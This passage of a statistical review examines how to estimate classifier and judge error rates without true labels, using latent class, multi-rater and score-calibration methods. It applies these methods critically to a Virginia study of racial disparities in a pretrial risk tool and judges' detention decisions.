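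Hui and Walter suggest that the two populations could be males and females. In an audit by sex, that choice would assume that the error rates are the same for both groups, which is what the audit is supposed to find out. If the rates can differ between the groups, there are ten unknowns and still only six numbers to estimate them from.

A model that wrongly assumes equal error rates across groups can still fit the data perfectly. Suppose that in group A, 38% of people have a recorded "yes", the tool flags 40%, and 23.6% have both. In group B, the figures are 24%, 30% and 12.8%. Hui and Walter's method reproduces all six numbers with a tool sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 80% in both groups, and prevalences of 40% in A and 20% in B. But group B's numbers fit equally well if its prevalence is also 40%, the record has a sensitivity of 60% and no false positives, and the tool's sensitivity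 is 53%. In that case the tool would miss 47% of cases in group B and 30% in group A, but the model's estimates would show a difference in prevalence instead.

An auditor could instead divide each racial group into two populations, perhaps by city, and apply the method within each group. The error rates could then differ by race but would have to be the same in both cities. This is a poor assumption for arrests, given how much arrest rates differed between Memphis and Nashville.

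### Three proxies in each group

In general, R proxies in S groups give (2^R − 1) × S independent frequencies. If every error rate can differ between groups, there are (2R + 1) × S unknowns.

| | Free numbers | Unknowns, same error rates in all groups | Unknowns, separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proxies, one group | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Two proxies, two groups | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Three proxies, one group | 7 | 7 | 7 |
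| Three proxies, two groups | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Four proxies, two groups | 30 | 10 | 18 |

Three conditionally independent proxies are therefore enough to estimate separate error rates for each group. An auditor could also test whether the rates are equal across groups by checking how much worse the model with eight unknowns fits than the model with fourteen.

In group B from the earlier example, 40% of people reoffend, the police catch 60% of reoffenders, and the tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of others. Suppose there is also a survey in which 50% of reoffenders admit an offence and 10% of others wrongly report one. The auditor sees only how many people have each combination of police record, survey answer and tool flag.

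| Per 1,000 people in group B | Arrested | Not arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reports an offence | 84 | 68 |
| Flagged, reports none | 84 | 164 |
| Not flagged, reports an offence | 36 | 72 |
| Not flagged, reports none | 36 | 456 |

The survey rules out a second explanation that would otherwise fit the data, in which the police caught every reoffender and only 24% of the group reoffended. If that were true, the tool's flags and the survey answers would be unrelated among the 760 people without an arrest, and about 43 of them would have both a flag and a reported offence. The actual number is 68, which suggests that some of the 760 did reoffend.

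The error rates follow from the three covariances, which are 0.072 for arrest and flag, 0.0576 for arrest and survey, and 0.048 for flag and survey. The auditor also needs a three-way measure, T. For each person, subtract each proxy's average from its value (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), multiply the three differences, and average the result over the group. Under conditional independence,

T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃,

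and therefore

T² / (C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / [p(1 − p)].

Here T is 0.00576 and the ratio is one sixth, so p is either 0.4 or 0.6. The second value is the label-switched solution, which would make every proxy worse than chance. With p = 0.4, the arrest record's J is

J₁ = √[C₁₂ × C₁₃ / (C₂₃ × p(1 − p))] = √(0.0864/0.24) = 0.6.

The sensitivity of arrest as a proxy is the share of people with an arrest plus (1 − p)J₁, or 0.24 + 0.36 = 60%. Its specificity is the share without an arrest plus pJ₁, or 0.76 + 0.24 = 100%. The same steps give a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% for the tool, and 50% and 90% for the survey. All six results equal the true values.

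Real samples would not give such exact answers. If four of the 84 people who were positive on all three proxies had not reported an offence, the estimated prevalence would be 42% and the estimated specificity of arrest would be 101%, which is impossible. The method also fails if one of the proxies is no better than chance, because its covariances with the other two are then zero.

### Several raters

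The proxies can also be the judgments of several people. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed a model for medical records in which observers may record the same patient's condition differently. The model estimates each observer's error rates without the true answers and allows more than two possible answers. Researchers now use it widely for training data labelled by several annotators.

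The calculation uses the same EM algorithm as the regression model for a single proxy, but it combines all the raters' answers on each case and gives more weight to more accurate raters. For example, suppose half of all cases are truly "yes". One rater who is right 95% of the time says "yes", while two raters who are right 60% of the time say "no". The odds of a true "yes" are 0.95/0.05 × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1. The model therefore gives "yes" a probability of 89%, although the majority said "no".

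A simpler approach is to treat one rater as the gold standard. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of the other raters.

The basic model assumes that each rater's error rates are the same for every case. A fairness audit would need separate rates for each demographic group, and therefore enough cases in each group that several raters have judged. The model also assumes that raters err independently. If several annotators mistake the same dialect for hostility, they will mislabel the same comments, and their agreement will raise the model's estimate that the labels are correct.

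### Proxies that share errors

Conditional independence is often implausible. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) gives two common reasons in medicine. Severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and tests that use the same biological mechanism tend to fail on the same patients. Several tests can also give false positives for the same uninfected person, for instance because of another parasite. Criminal records have similar problems. A serious offence is more likely to lead to an arrest and to a conviction, and a conviction usually requires an arrest.

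The three-proxy example shows what shared errors do. Take the earlier case of a score trained on arrest records, which flags reoffenders 25 percentage points more often if the police catch them, and add the survey, whose errors are independent of the other two. An auditor who assumes that all three proxies are independent would obtain these estimates:

| | Group A, true | Group A, estimated | Group B, true | Group B, estimated |
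|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40% | 38% | 40% | 33% |
| Sensitivity of arrest | 90% | 94.5% | 60% | 72% |
| Sensitivity of the tool | 70% | 72.5% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate of the tool | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity of the survey | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate of the survey | 10% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

The model treats the extra agreement between arrests and flags as accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of both proxies. The effect is larger in group B, where the police miss more people. The audit would wrongly conclude that group B reoffends less and that the tool is better at identifying that group's reoffenders. The auditor could not detect the error from the data, because the model has seven unknowns and fits the seven numbers in each group exactly.

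Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) found the same pattern in a large simulation, reported in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. A latent class model sorts people into unobserved classes, here those with and without the outcome. They simulated four tests, two of which shared errors among people with the disease, under 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence, sample size and strength of dependence. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivities of the two linked tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in some cases by about 40. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivities only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, they did so only 5% of the time, because a larger sample narrows the intervals without moving them closer to the true values.

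Four tests supply 15 numbers for estimating nine unknowns, so an analyst can check how well the model fits. In the simulations, the usual checks detected a poor fit in 65% to 74% of datasets but rarely identified the cause. They flagged the two linked tests only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 50% to 65% of the time.

One simulated case shows how this result arises. All four tests were 90% accurate, so any pair with independent errors would agree on 82% of people. Two of the tests shared errors, which raised their agreement to 87%. The fitted model nearly matched this, at 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. It then predicted that the other two would agree on only 79% of people, when they actually agreed on 82%, so the larger misfit appeared in the pair with independent errors. The checks did work in some cases where the independent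 tests were much more accurate than the tests that shared errors.

An analyst can add terms for shared errors to the model, but the data limit how many. Four proxies form six pairs, and each pair could share errors among people with the outcome, people without it, or both. That makes 12 possible terms, with only six spare numbers in the data to estimate them. Keddie and colleagues reduce the number of terms by assuming that some unmeasured characteristic, such as disease severity, affects several tests to the same degree. They recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations.

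This works best when the analyst knows which tests are likely to share errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the right dependence terms performed much better than models that assumed independence, although their performance varied. The paper also tested including a dependence term for every pair of tests and using a statistical penalty to shrink the unnecessary terms towards zero. This gave reasonable results when the tests shared errors only for people with the disease, but the algorithm often failed to converge when the dependence was more complex. If one proxy depends directly on another, as when a judge sees a tool's recommendation, the analyst can model that order explicitly.

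Language models used as raters share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold standard was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With k raters and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent raters that would be equally informative is

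k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

which here is about 2.2. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent raters of the same accuracy would almost never have been. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent raters. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps. These are no longer the newest models, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models, which were worth about 3.5 independent raters on one benchmark.

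Even a few gold-standard labels can reveal such problems. In group B of the example with shared errors, 160 of the 760 people without an arrest reoffended, but the three-proxy model implies only 93. If an auditor could find out whether 200 of these people reoffended, the expected number of reoffenders would be 42, compared with 25 under the model. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

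### Scores and a small labelled sample

Many tools produce a score, which contains more information than a yes-or-no flag. An auditor who knows the probability of the true outcome at each score can estimate the tool's error rates from the scores alone, without labels. For example, the tool's sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities over the people it flags, divided by their sum over everyone. But a score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance of the outcome, and the chance at the same score may differ between groups.

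*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses a small labelled sample to estimate how scores relate to the true label. Its motivating example is a tool with a sensitivity of 95% in one group and 90% in another. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group have the outcome. An auditor using only labelled data would need about 96,000 labels to have a 95% chance of estimating the gap in sensitivity to within one percentage point.

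Their method converts each score s into a probability with the curve

f(s) = 1 / [1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s))].

If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the score is already correct. Each group has its own a, b and c, but the model assumes that they come from a common distribution, so the estimates for a group with few labels also use data from the other groups. The method then applies the curves to the unlabelled scores, repeating the calculation for many plausible values of a, b and c to get a range for the gap between groups.

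Ji and colleagues tested the method on standard fairness datasets by hiding most of the labels. The table gives the average error in the estimated sensitivity gap for one type of classifier, a small neural network, with 200 labels. The comparison method is a Bayesian estimate from the labels alone.

| Dataset and groups | Error with labels alone (points) | Error with unlabelled scores added (points) |
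|---|---|---|
| Census income, race | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Census income, sex | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Bank marketing, age | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| COMPAS data, race | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS data, sex | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| German credit, sex | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The unlabelled scores helped in nearly every case. With only 10 labels, they reduced the error in the estimated racial gap in accuracy on the COMPAS data from 21.0 to 4.2 points. However, Ji and colleagues trained the classifiers themselves. The COMPAS labels also record rearrests, so the error rates are for rearrest, not reoffending.

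The method also depends on the shape of the curve. Ji and colleagues noticed that their intervals became too narrow as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell later found the same problem in simulated data where the scores' accuracy depended on both the group and another characteristic. With 400 labels, the method's 95% intervals contained the true gap in sensitivity only about 70% of the time, and with 1,000 labels, less than 40%. The method also substantially underestimated the gap, so an auditor would have been confident that the tool was fairer than it was.

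Gao and Gronsbell avoid this bias by including the tool's flag as a separate variable in the model that fills in the missing outcomes. Fitting the model then makes the predicted number of cases match the actual number in the labelled sample, both among the people the tool flags and among those it doesn't. The estimated error rates are therefore correct in large samples even if the model is wrong about individual scores, though a poor model reduces the benefit of the unlabelled data.

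If several classifiers predict the same outcome, their scores can serve as multiple proxies. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) models the joint distribution of the scores separately for people with and without the outcome. It uses an algorithm like Dawid and Skene's to estimate each unlabelled person's probability of having the outcome, while keeping the known labels fixed. The method does not assume that the classifiers err independently, which is a considerable advantage because classifiers trained on similar data rarely err independently. Without this assumption, however, the unlabelled data alone cannot determine which people have the outcome, so the estimates depend more on the labels and on the starting values, which come from the classifiers' average score.

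With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the method estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average across five tasks, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method. Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated performance by subgroup for classifiers that predict critical outcomes in hospital patients. The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the error from using the 20 labels alone, averaged over subgroups and four measures of performance.

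| | Age groups | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The new method clearly outperformed Ji and colleagues' method for sex, but only slightly for age and race. Its advantage over using labels alone shrank quickly as more labels became available. For accuracy, it reduced the error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100.

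The subgroup results are of limited use for a fairness audit. The four measures do not include sensitivity or the false positive rate, and the table shows errors in the performance estimates for each subgroup, not in the estimated gaps between subgroups. More importantly, Shanmugam and colleagues estimate one relationship between scores and outcomes and apply it to every subgroup. This assumes that two patients with the same scores have the same risk regardless of race, which an audit of calibration is meant to test. If the classifiers all underestimated the risk of Black patients, the method would infer too few true cases among them and underestimate how many the classifiers miss. An auditor could fit the model separately for each group, but would then need labels from every group, and 20 labels in total might include nobody from a small group who had the outcome.

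## A two-stage model of a risk tool and a judge, applied in Virginia

The Virginia judges saw the recommendation of the VPRAI risk tool before making their decisions, so the recommendation and the decision are not independent evidence of pretrial failure (reoffending before trial or missing a court date). Hochstedler Webb and colleagues built a model that follows this order, with the recommendation as the first proxy for pretrial failure and the judge's decision as the second. The results could matter well beyond one county, because about 34 million people live in places that use the tool.

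### The equations

Y*₁ equals 1 if the tool recommends detention, and Y*₂ equals 1 if the judge detains the defendant. As in the single-proxy model, X stands for characteristics that predict the true outcome and Z for those that predict errors. In the Virginia study, Z is race (1 for Black and 0 for white defendants), and X does not include race. The model has three sets of logistic regressions.

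True outcome:

logit P(Y=1) = β₀ + βX

Tool's recommendation:

logit P(Y*₁=1 | Y=1) = a₁ + b₁Z

logit P(Y*₁=1 | Y=0) = a₀ + b₀Z

Judge's decision, for each recommendation r and true outcome y:

logit P(Y*₂=1 | Y*₁=r, Y=y) = c_ry + d_ry Z

The last line stands for four equations, since r and y can each be 0 or 1. Together they can describe judges who follow the tool always, never or to any degree in between.

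An audit also needs the judge's overall error rates, which are averages over the two possible recommendations. If Se₁ and Sp₁ are the tool's sensitivity and specificity, then

judge's sensitivity = Se₁ × P(Y*₂=1 | Y*₁=1, Y=1) + (1 − Se₁) × P(Y*₂=1 | Y*₁=0, Y=1)

judge's specificity = Sp₁ × P(Y*₂=0 | Y*₁=0, Y=0) + (1 − Sp₁) × P(Y*₂=0 | Y*₁=1, Y=0).

The main estimation method is again the EM algorithm, with a correction for label switching that assumes the tool is better than chance. The E-step now uses both proxies to calculate w, the probability that a defendant would fail. For a defendant with recommendation r and decision d, let

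A = p × P(Y*₁=r | Y=1) × P(Y*₂=d | Y*₁=r, Y=1)

B = (1 − p) × P(Y*₁=r | Y=0) × P(Y*₂=d | Y*₁=r, Y=0),

where p is the probability of failure given X. Then w = A / (A + B). The last factor in each line is new. It makes the judge's decision count only for what it adds to the recommendation. If judges always followed the tool, this factor would be the same in both lines, and w would depend on the recommendation alone.

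In the rest of each round, the algorithm fits seven weighted regressions: one for the true outcome, two for the recommendation and four for the decision. In the code that Hochstedler Webb and Wells published later, it starts from a naive regression of the recommendation on X, with every error rate set to 50%.

### Why the second proxy does not replace the logistic curve

Without X, each racial group has seven unknowns: the failure rate, two error rates for the tool and four detention rates for the judge. Each group has four observed combinations of recommendation and decision, whose proportions sum to one, so only three are independent. The two groups together have 14 unknowns and six independent proportions, so the remaining information has to come from the characteristics in X.

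Dividing defendants into more types does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a group contains low-risk defendants, of whom 10% would fail, and high-risk defendants, of whom 40% would. The tool recommends detention for 80% of those who would fail and for nobody else. Judges detain 90% of those who would fail and 40% of the others. The records would then show these shares:

| | Low-risk defendants | High-risk defendants |
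|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 8% | 32% |
| Judge detains | 45% | 60% |

The records would look the same if the failure rates were 20% and 80%, the tool's sensitivity were 40%, and judges detained 65% of those who would fail. With suitable values for the judge's four detention rates, each combination of recommendation and decision would also occur just as often under either set of values. Adding medium-risk defendants would not show which set is correct, because doubling their failure rate would also fit the records.

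In general, the records leave two quantities undetermined no matter how many types of defendant there are, as with a single proxy. If the judge's errors were independent of the tool's, the judge would have two error rates instead of four, and Hui and Walter's method could estimate everything without assuming a curve. Letting the judge depend on the tool makes the model more realistic, but the two added error rates offset the extra information from the second proxy.

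The model therefore still relies on the logistic curve. If failure rates follow such a curve, doubling them will generally produce rates that do not. The tool's error rates vary only by race, so they are uniquely determined within each group under the conditions of Duan and colleagues' theorem.

The theorem also requires X to affect the recommendation only through the true outcome, which is very unlikely here. The VPRAI calculates its recommendation from criminal history, employment, drug use and the current charge, and the first three overlap with the study's X. Two defendants who would both appear in court and stay out of trouble can easily get different recommendations because only one has a job.

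### Simulations

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings, each with 500 datasets. In the first setting, each dataset had 1,000 people, about 65% of whom had the true outcome, and both proxies made many errors. The table shows how often each proxy was right. The rates for the second proxy apply to people whom the first proxy classified correctly.

| | True rate | EM estimate | Bayesian estimate |
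|---|---|---|---|
| First proxy, outcome present | 85.2% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| First proxy, outcome absent | 82.2% | 81.6% | 89.7% |
| Second proxy, outcome present | 90.3% | 90.1% | 97.8% |
| Second proxy, outcome absent | 85.3% | 85.1% | 97.3% |

The EM estimates are very close to the true values, but the Bayesian version overestimates the accuracy of both proxies. This is probably because it models the recommendation and the decision as two separate variables and doesn't use how often they occur together in the same person. That leaves it little information about the second proxy, so the prior matters more. The simulations used a prior that is uniform from −10 to 10 on the logit scale, which favors extreme rates. For a person with Z = 0, it gives a 78% chance that a rate is below 10% or above 90%.

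With 10,000 people and fewer errors, EM estimated all the rates to within about 0.2 percentage points. But the study reports numerical problems in many of these datasets and describes scaling to large samples as unfinished work. The researchers did not run the Bayesian version at this size because it took about three and a half hours for 1,000 people, compared with 25 seconds for EM.

In the other two settings, one of the proxies made no errors of at least one kind. EM correctly estimated rates close to 100%, but the coefficients behind them were very unstable, with one intercept off by 44 on average. On the logit scale, −20 and −60 both mean a probability of practically zero, so both fit the data almost equally well.

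The naive estimates in the two-stage simulations are harder to believe and may contain a mistake. For a coefficient whose true value is −2, they are off by only 0.03 on average, and a regression on records with about 8% errors should not be that accurate. In the earlier simulations of the single-proxy model, with 10,000 people and similar error rates, a naive regression estimated the same coefficient as −1.36.

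The simulated data were also much more favourable than the Virginia data. The outcome was common, and X affected the proxies only through the outcome. In the first setting, the smallest group defined by true outcome and first proxy contained about 63 people per dataset. Even so, one coefficient for the judge in that group had a typical error of 3.1, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 96%.

### The defendants

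The records cover people admitted in Prince William County between January 2016 and December 2019. The study includes only charges for which the researchers could reconstruct the tool's recommendation: non-violent and violent misdemeanours, driving under the influence and firearm charges. After they removed incomplete records, 1,990 defendants remained.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
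| Number | 1,003 | 987 |
| Average number of previous missed court dates | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Unemployed | 29% | 35% |
| History of drug abuse | 34% | 44% |
| Average number of previous violent arrests | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| Tool recommends detention | 70 (7%) | 189 (19%) |
| Judge detains | 451 (45%) | 587 (59%) |

(The study gives the overall share with a history of drug abuse as 77.7%, but 779 of 1,990 is 39%. The printed figure comes from dividing by the number of white defendants.)

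Judges detained four times as many people as the tool recommended detaining. The study does not report a full breakdown, but its naive coefficients imply one. When the tool recommended detention, judges detained 58 of 70 white defendants and 165 of 189 Black defendants. When it recommended release, they detained 393 of 933 white defendants (42%) and 422 of 798 Black defendants (53%).

### The estimates

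The model estimates an overall failure rate of 17.9%. An employed defendant with no history of drug abuse, missed court dates or violent arrests has an estimated 3% chance of failure. For an unemployed defendant with a history of drug abuse, the chance is 31%, and one previous missed court date raises it to 60%.

The study reports error rates as percentages. Combining them with the totals above gives approximate numbers of people.

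| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 142 | 213 |
| Would fail, tool recommends detention | 70 (49.3%) | 183 (86.0%) |
| Would fail, judge detains | 109 (76.8%) | 190 (88.8%) |
| Would not fail | 861 | 774 |
| Would not fail, tool recommends detention | 0 (0.0%) | 6 (0.7%) |
| Would not fail, judge detains | 342 (39.7%) | 397 (51.4%) |

On these estimates, the tool has almost perfect specificity (99.6% overall) but misses half of the white defendants who would fail, compared with 14% of the Black defendants who would. Judges detain Black defendants about 12 percentage points more often than white defendants, both among those who would fail and among those who would not. Judges therefore distinguish between defendants who would and would not fail equally well in each group, with a Youden's J of 0.37 for both.

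The study calls the last row wrongful detention and describes it as happening in 51.4% of cases involving Black defendants, but that percentage is calculated only among Black defendants who would not fail. Judges wrongfully detain 34% of all white defendants and 40% of all Black defendants. Among detained defendants, the detention is wrongful for 76% of white defendants and 68% of Black defendants. An audit based on predictive parity would therefore find the judges' detention decisions less accurate for white defendants, the same kind of conflict between criteria as in the COMPAS dispute.

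The correction accounts for little of the racial gap in wrongful detention. Nearly everyone who would not fail has a release recommendation, and the model classifies only about 72 white and 30 Black defendants with that recommendation as failures. The gap of 11.7 percentage points is therefore close to the 10.8-point gap in raw detention rates among people the tool recommended releasing. As long as few of those people would really have failed, the finding about judges depends less on the details of the model.

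The gap in the tool's sensitivity depends much more on the model. If the tool caught 86% of failures in both groups, its 70 detention recommendations for white defendants would imply 81 failures instead of 142. The 70 recommendations alone fit both numbers equally well. The model estimates 142 because it leaves race out of X, which assumes that Black and white defendants with similar histories have equal risk. When the tool recommends detention for fewer of the white defendants, the model therefore treats the difference as missed failures. But the tool also uses the current charge, which is not in X. If Black and white defendants with similar histories faced different charges, their true risks might differ, and the tool could be right to treat them differently.

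The E-step shows how this assumption affects individuals. The table applies the published estimates to unemployed defendants with a history of drug abuse but no missed court dates or violent arrests. These defendants all have a 31% chance of failure before the algorithm takes the proxies into account.

| Recommendation and decision | White defendant | Black defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: detain, judge: detain | 100% | 98% |
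| Tool: detain, judge: release | 100% | 99.5% |
| Tool: release, judge: detain | 29% | 11% |
| Tool: release, judge: release | 10% | 0% |

In this model, a defendant whom the tool recommends detaining is almost certain to fail, whatever the judge decides. Among defendants whom the tool recommends releasing, a white defendant has a much higher estimated chance of failure than a Black defendant with the same history and the same decision from the judge, because the model assumes that the tool misses more failures among white defendants.

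### Signs of instability

One of the race coefficients for the judge's decision is 15.6, with a standard error of 183. It applies to defendants whom the tool recommended for release but who would fail. About 30 of them are Black, and the model estimates that judges detained all 30. This is an example of separation, which *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes as covariates predicting the outcome perfectly, so that no ordinary best estimate exists. A coefficient of 10 would fit almost as well as 15.6.

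If judges detained every Black defendant in this category, then none of the 376 Black defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and the judge wanted to release would have failed, which is implausible. The next section covers Hochstedler Webb and Wells's later comparison of the model's predictions with recorded outcomes for released defendants.

A less obvious problem affects defendants who would not fail but whom the tool recommended detaining. The estimates put about six Black defendants and no white defendants in this category, yet the model produces detention rates for both groups, 97% for Black defendants and 0.2% for white defendants. The race coefficient is 9.8 with a standard error of only 1.9, which makes the difference look well established. The study cites this result in concluding that Black defendants who would not fail are more likely to be detained "regardless of VPRAI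 recommendations", but for detention recommendations there are effectively no white defendants to compare with the six Black defendants. The 97% also exceeds the 87% detention rate for Black defendants who would fail and have the same recommendation. Under the model, a judge's decision to release a Black defendant whom the tool recommended detaining is therefore slight evidence that the defendant would fail.

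Some standard errors are impossibly small. For defendants who would not fail and whom the tool recommended releasing, the race coefficient for the judge's decision is 0.459, with a standard error of 0.018. Even if we knew exactly who belonged in this category, the standard error could not be below about 0.10. The single-proxy heart attack study had the same problem. Here it does not overturn the finding about judges, because a coefficient of 0.459 would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.10. But the published precision is unreliable, including for the coefficients that predict failure. For unemployment, the standard error is 0.056, compared with 0.152 in the naive regression, even though the corrected model is harder to estimate because it must infer who would fail.

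Penalised estimation can keep coefficients from diverging to infinity. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) describes one popular version, Firth's correction, and warns that analysts who don't notice separation may take the coefficients at face value. A JSM conference listing, *Kimberly Hochstedler Webb* (2026), includes a talk she co-authored on a penalised approach to misclassified categorical outcomes. A penalty would give more sensible estimates for these small categories, but it could not supply the missing information about the people in them.

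Webb's *Research Statement* proposes another remedy, limiting misclassification rates to less than 50% during estimation. If the limit applied to each racial group, it would rule out the current estimate that the tool misses 50.7% of white defendants' failures. It is hard to say how much the other estimates would change.

### How the researchers interpret the results

In the estimates of Hochstedler Webb and colleagues, judges misclassify roughly 43% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants. The tool misclassifies 4% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants, mainly because it is more lenient towards white defendants who would fail and so misses more of them. The researchers conclude that both the tool and, to a greater extent, judges misclassify Black defendants more often, but their estimates support this only for judges. They suggest that judges may also give white defendants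 "the benefit of the doubt" more often.

The text is also inconsistent with the tables on the effect of the correction. According to the text, most of the coefficients for predictors of failure are smaller after correction, but all four are larger in the current table. For example, the coefficient for previous missed court dates rises from 1.03 to 1.22. The sentence fits the first version of the paper by Hochstedler Webb and colleagues, which had different naive estimates with very large standard errors. A later revision replaced those estimates but kept the sentence and the doubtful naive figures in the simulations.

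The researchers argue that risk tools may entrench or worsen the racial inequality they are supposed to reduce, and that the results have implications for every jurisdiction that uses such tools. These are broad conclusions to draw from one county and a limited set of charges. The study also does not show what judges would have done without the tool. If its estimates are right, following the tool in every case would have led to about six wrongful detentions instead of 739, but would have released 102 people who would fail instead of 57. The racial difference in wrongful detention would almost have disappeared. By these estimates, most of the harm to defendants who would not fail comes from judges overriding recommendations to release. Webb says in a later summary that Black defendants receive more punitive sentences on average, but the study analyses detention before trial and has no data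 on sentences.

The model assumes that the predictors contain no errors, which the researchers consider unlikely for arrest records and demographic data. The number of previous violent arrests is a particular concern because it depends on policing as well as behaviour. They also acknowledge that the model handles only yes-or-no outcomes, so it cannot use the tool's underlying score or distinguish between bail conditions.

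The researchers also assume that all decisions are independent, although only 17 judicial officers made them, an average of 117 each. Some officers are probably stricter than others. If the correlation between decisions by the same officer were just 0.02, the variance of the overall detention rate would be more than three times what it would be if the decisions were independent. The racial gap would be less affected if every officer saw a similar mix of defendants. But if stricter officers heard more cases with Black defendants, part of the gap would be due to which officer heard each case. Researchers could check this by fitting a model with a separate term for each officer.

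Outside researchers cannot easily run that check, because the agreement with the Virginia agency restricts access to the data, though the COMBO software includes a synthetic version, according to its *Package index*. Hochstedler Webb and Wells used the real data again in 2025 and obtained the same estimates, but they applied the same model to the same 1,990 defendants, so this is not a replication.

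## Whether the latent variable is the outcome of interest

A latent outcome model sorts people into two unobserved classes, and the analyst names them. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues called one class in the Virginia data "pretrial failure". The model only requires a yes-or-no variable whose probability follows a logistic curve in the risk factors and which accounts for the recommendations and detention decisions. That variable could be whether someone misses court or reoffends, but whether they have the kind of record that the tool scores highly could fit at least as well.

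Social scientists treat this as a problem of measurement validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, the thing an analyst wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces the numbers. It argues that many harms from unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the two. One of its examples is a type of model that American health care organisations used to find the patients with the greatest needs. The model predicted each patient's future costs, but Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because their access to care differed. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

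More proxies would not have solved this problem if they all measured spending. With three independent records of each patient's spending, an analyst could estimate how often each record was wrong about who is expensive to treat, but not how often it was wrong about who is ill.

### Risk factors that are also the tool's inputs

The Virginia model assumes that missed court dates, unemployment, drug history and violent arrests affect the tool's recommendation only by making failure more or less likely. The tool's manual, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (2018), contradicts this by defining the score as a sum of points for eight items.

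| Item | Points | In the study's outcome equation? |
|---|---|---|
| Current felony charge for drugs, theft or fraud | 3 | No |
| Already under supervision, such as probation | 2 | No |
| Another charge pending | 2 | No |
| Previous conviction | 2 | No |
| History of drug abuse | 2 | Yes |
| Unemployed at arrest | 1 | Yes |
| Two or more missed court dates | 1 | Yes, as a count |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 | Violent arrests instead |

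A history of drug abuse adds two points to the score whether or not the defendant would fail. Suppose that 20% of defendants would fail, regardless of drug history, but that the tool recommended detention for 24% of those with a drug history and 6% of the others. A model with no false positives and a sensitivity of 60% would estimate failure rates of 40% and 10%, so drug history would appear to quadruple the risk of failure when it affects only the score.

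The tool changed during the 2016 to 2019 study period. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI)* (2009) describes an earlier version with some different items, such as how long the defendant had lived at the same address. That version also scored drug abuse, employment, missed court dates and violent convictions, so both versions overlap with the study's risk factors.

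State data give some idea of how much this matters. *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018) gives the odds ratios behind the tool's current points, estimated from 14,383 defendants under pretrial supervision in 2013 and 2014. The state recorded whether each defendant missed court, had a new arrest or broke the conditions of release. The table compares these odds ratios with those implied by the Virginia study's coefficients for the tool's recommendation and for the latent outcome.

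| | Recorded failure | "Detain" recommendation | Latent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of drug abuse | 1.6 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Unemployed | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Two missed court dates | 1.2 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| Two violent convictions (arrests in the study) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The odds ratios for the latent outcome follow much the same pattern as those for the recommendation but are somewhat larger. For drug history and missed court dates, they are very far from the odds ratios for recorded failure. The comparison is rough because the state's figures cover only supervised defendants, include violations of release conditions, and adjust for other items on the list. These differences could explain a moderate gap, but probably not one as large as that between 1.6 and 7.2.

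Adding drug history and the other items to the error equations would let them affect the recommendation directly, but an analyst could then separate that effect from their effect on failure only by relying on the shape of the logistic curve.

### Leaving race out of the outcome equation

The outcome equation leaves out race, so the model attributes to the tool any racial difference in risk that the four risk factors do not capture.

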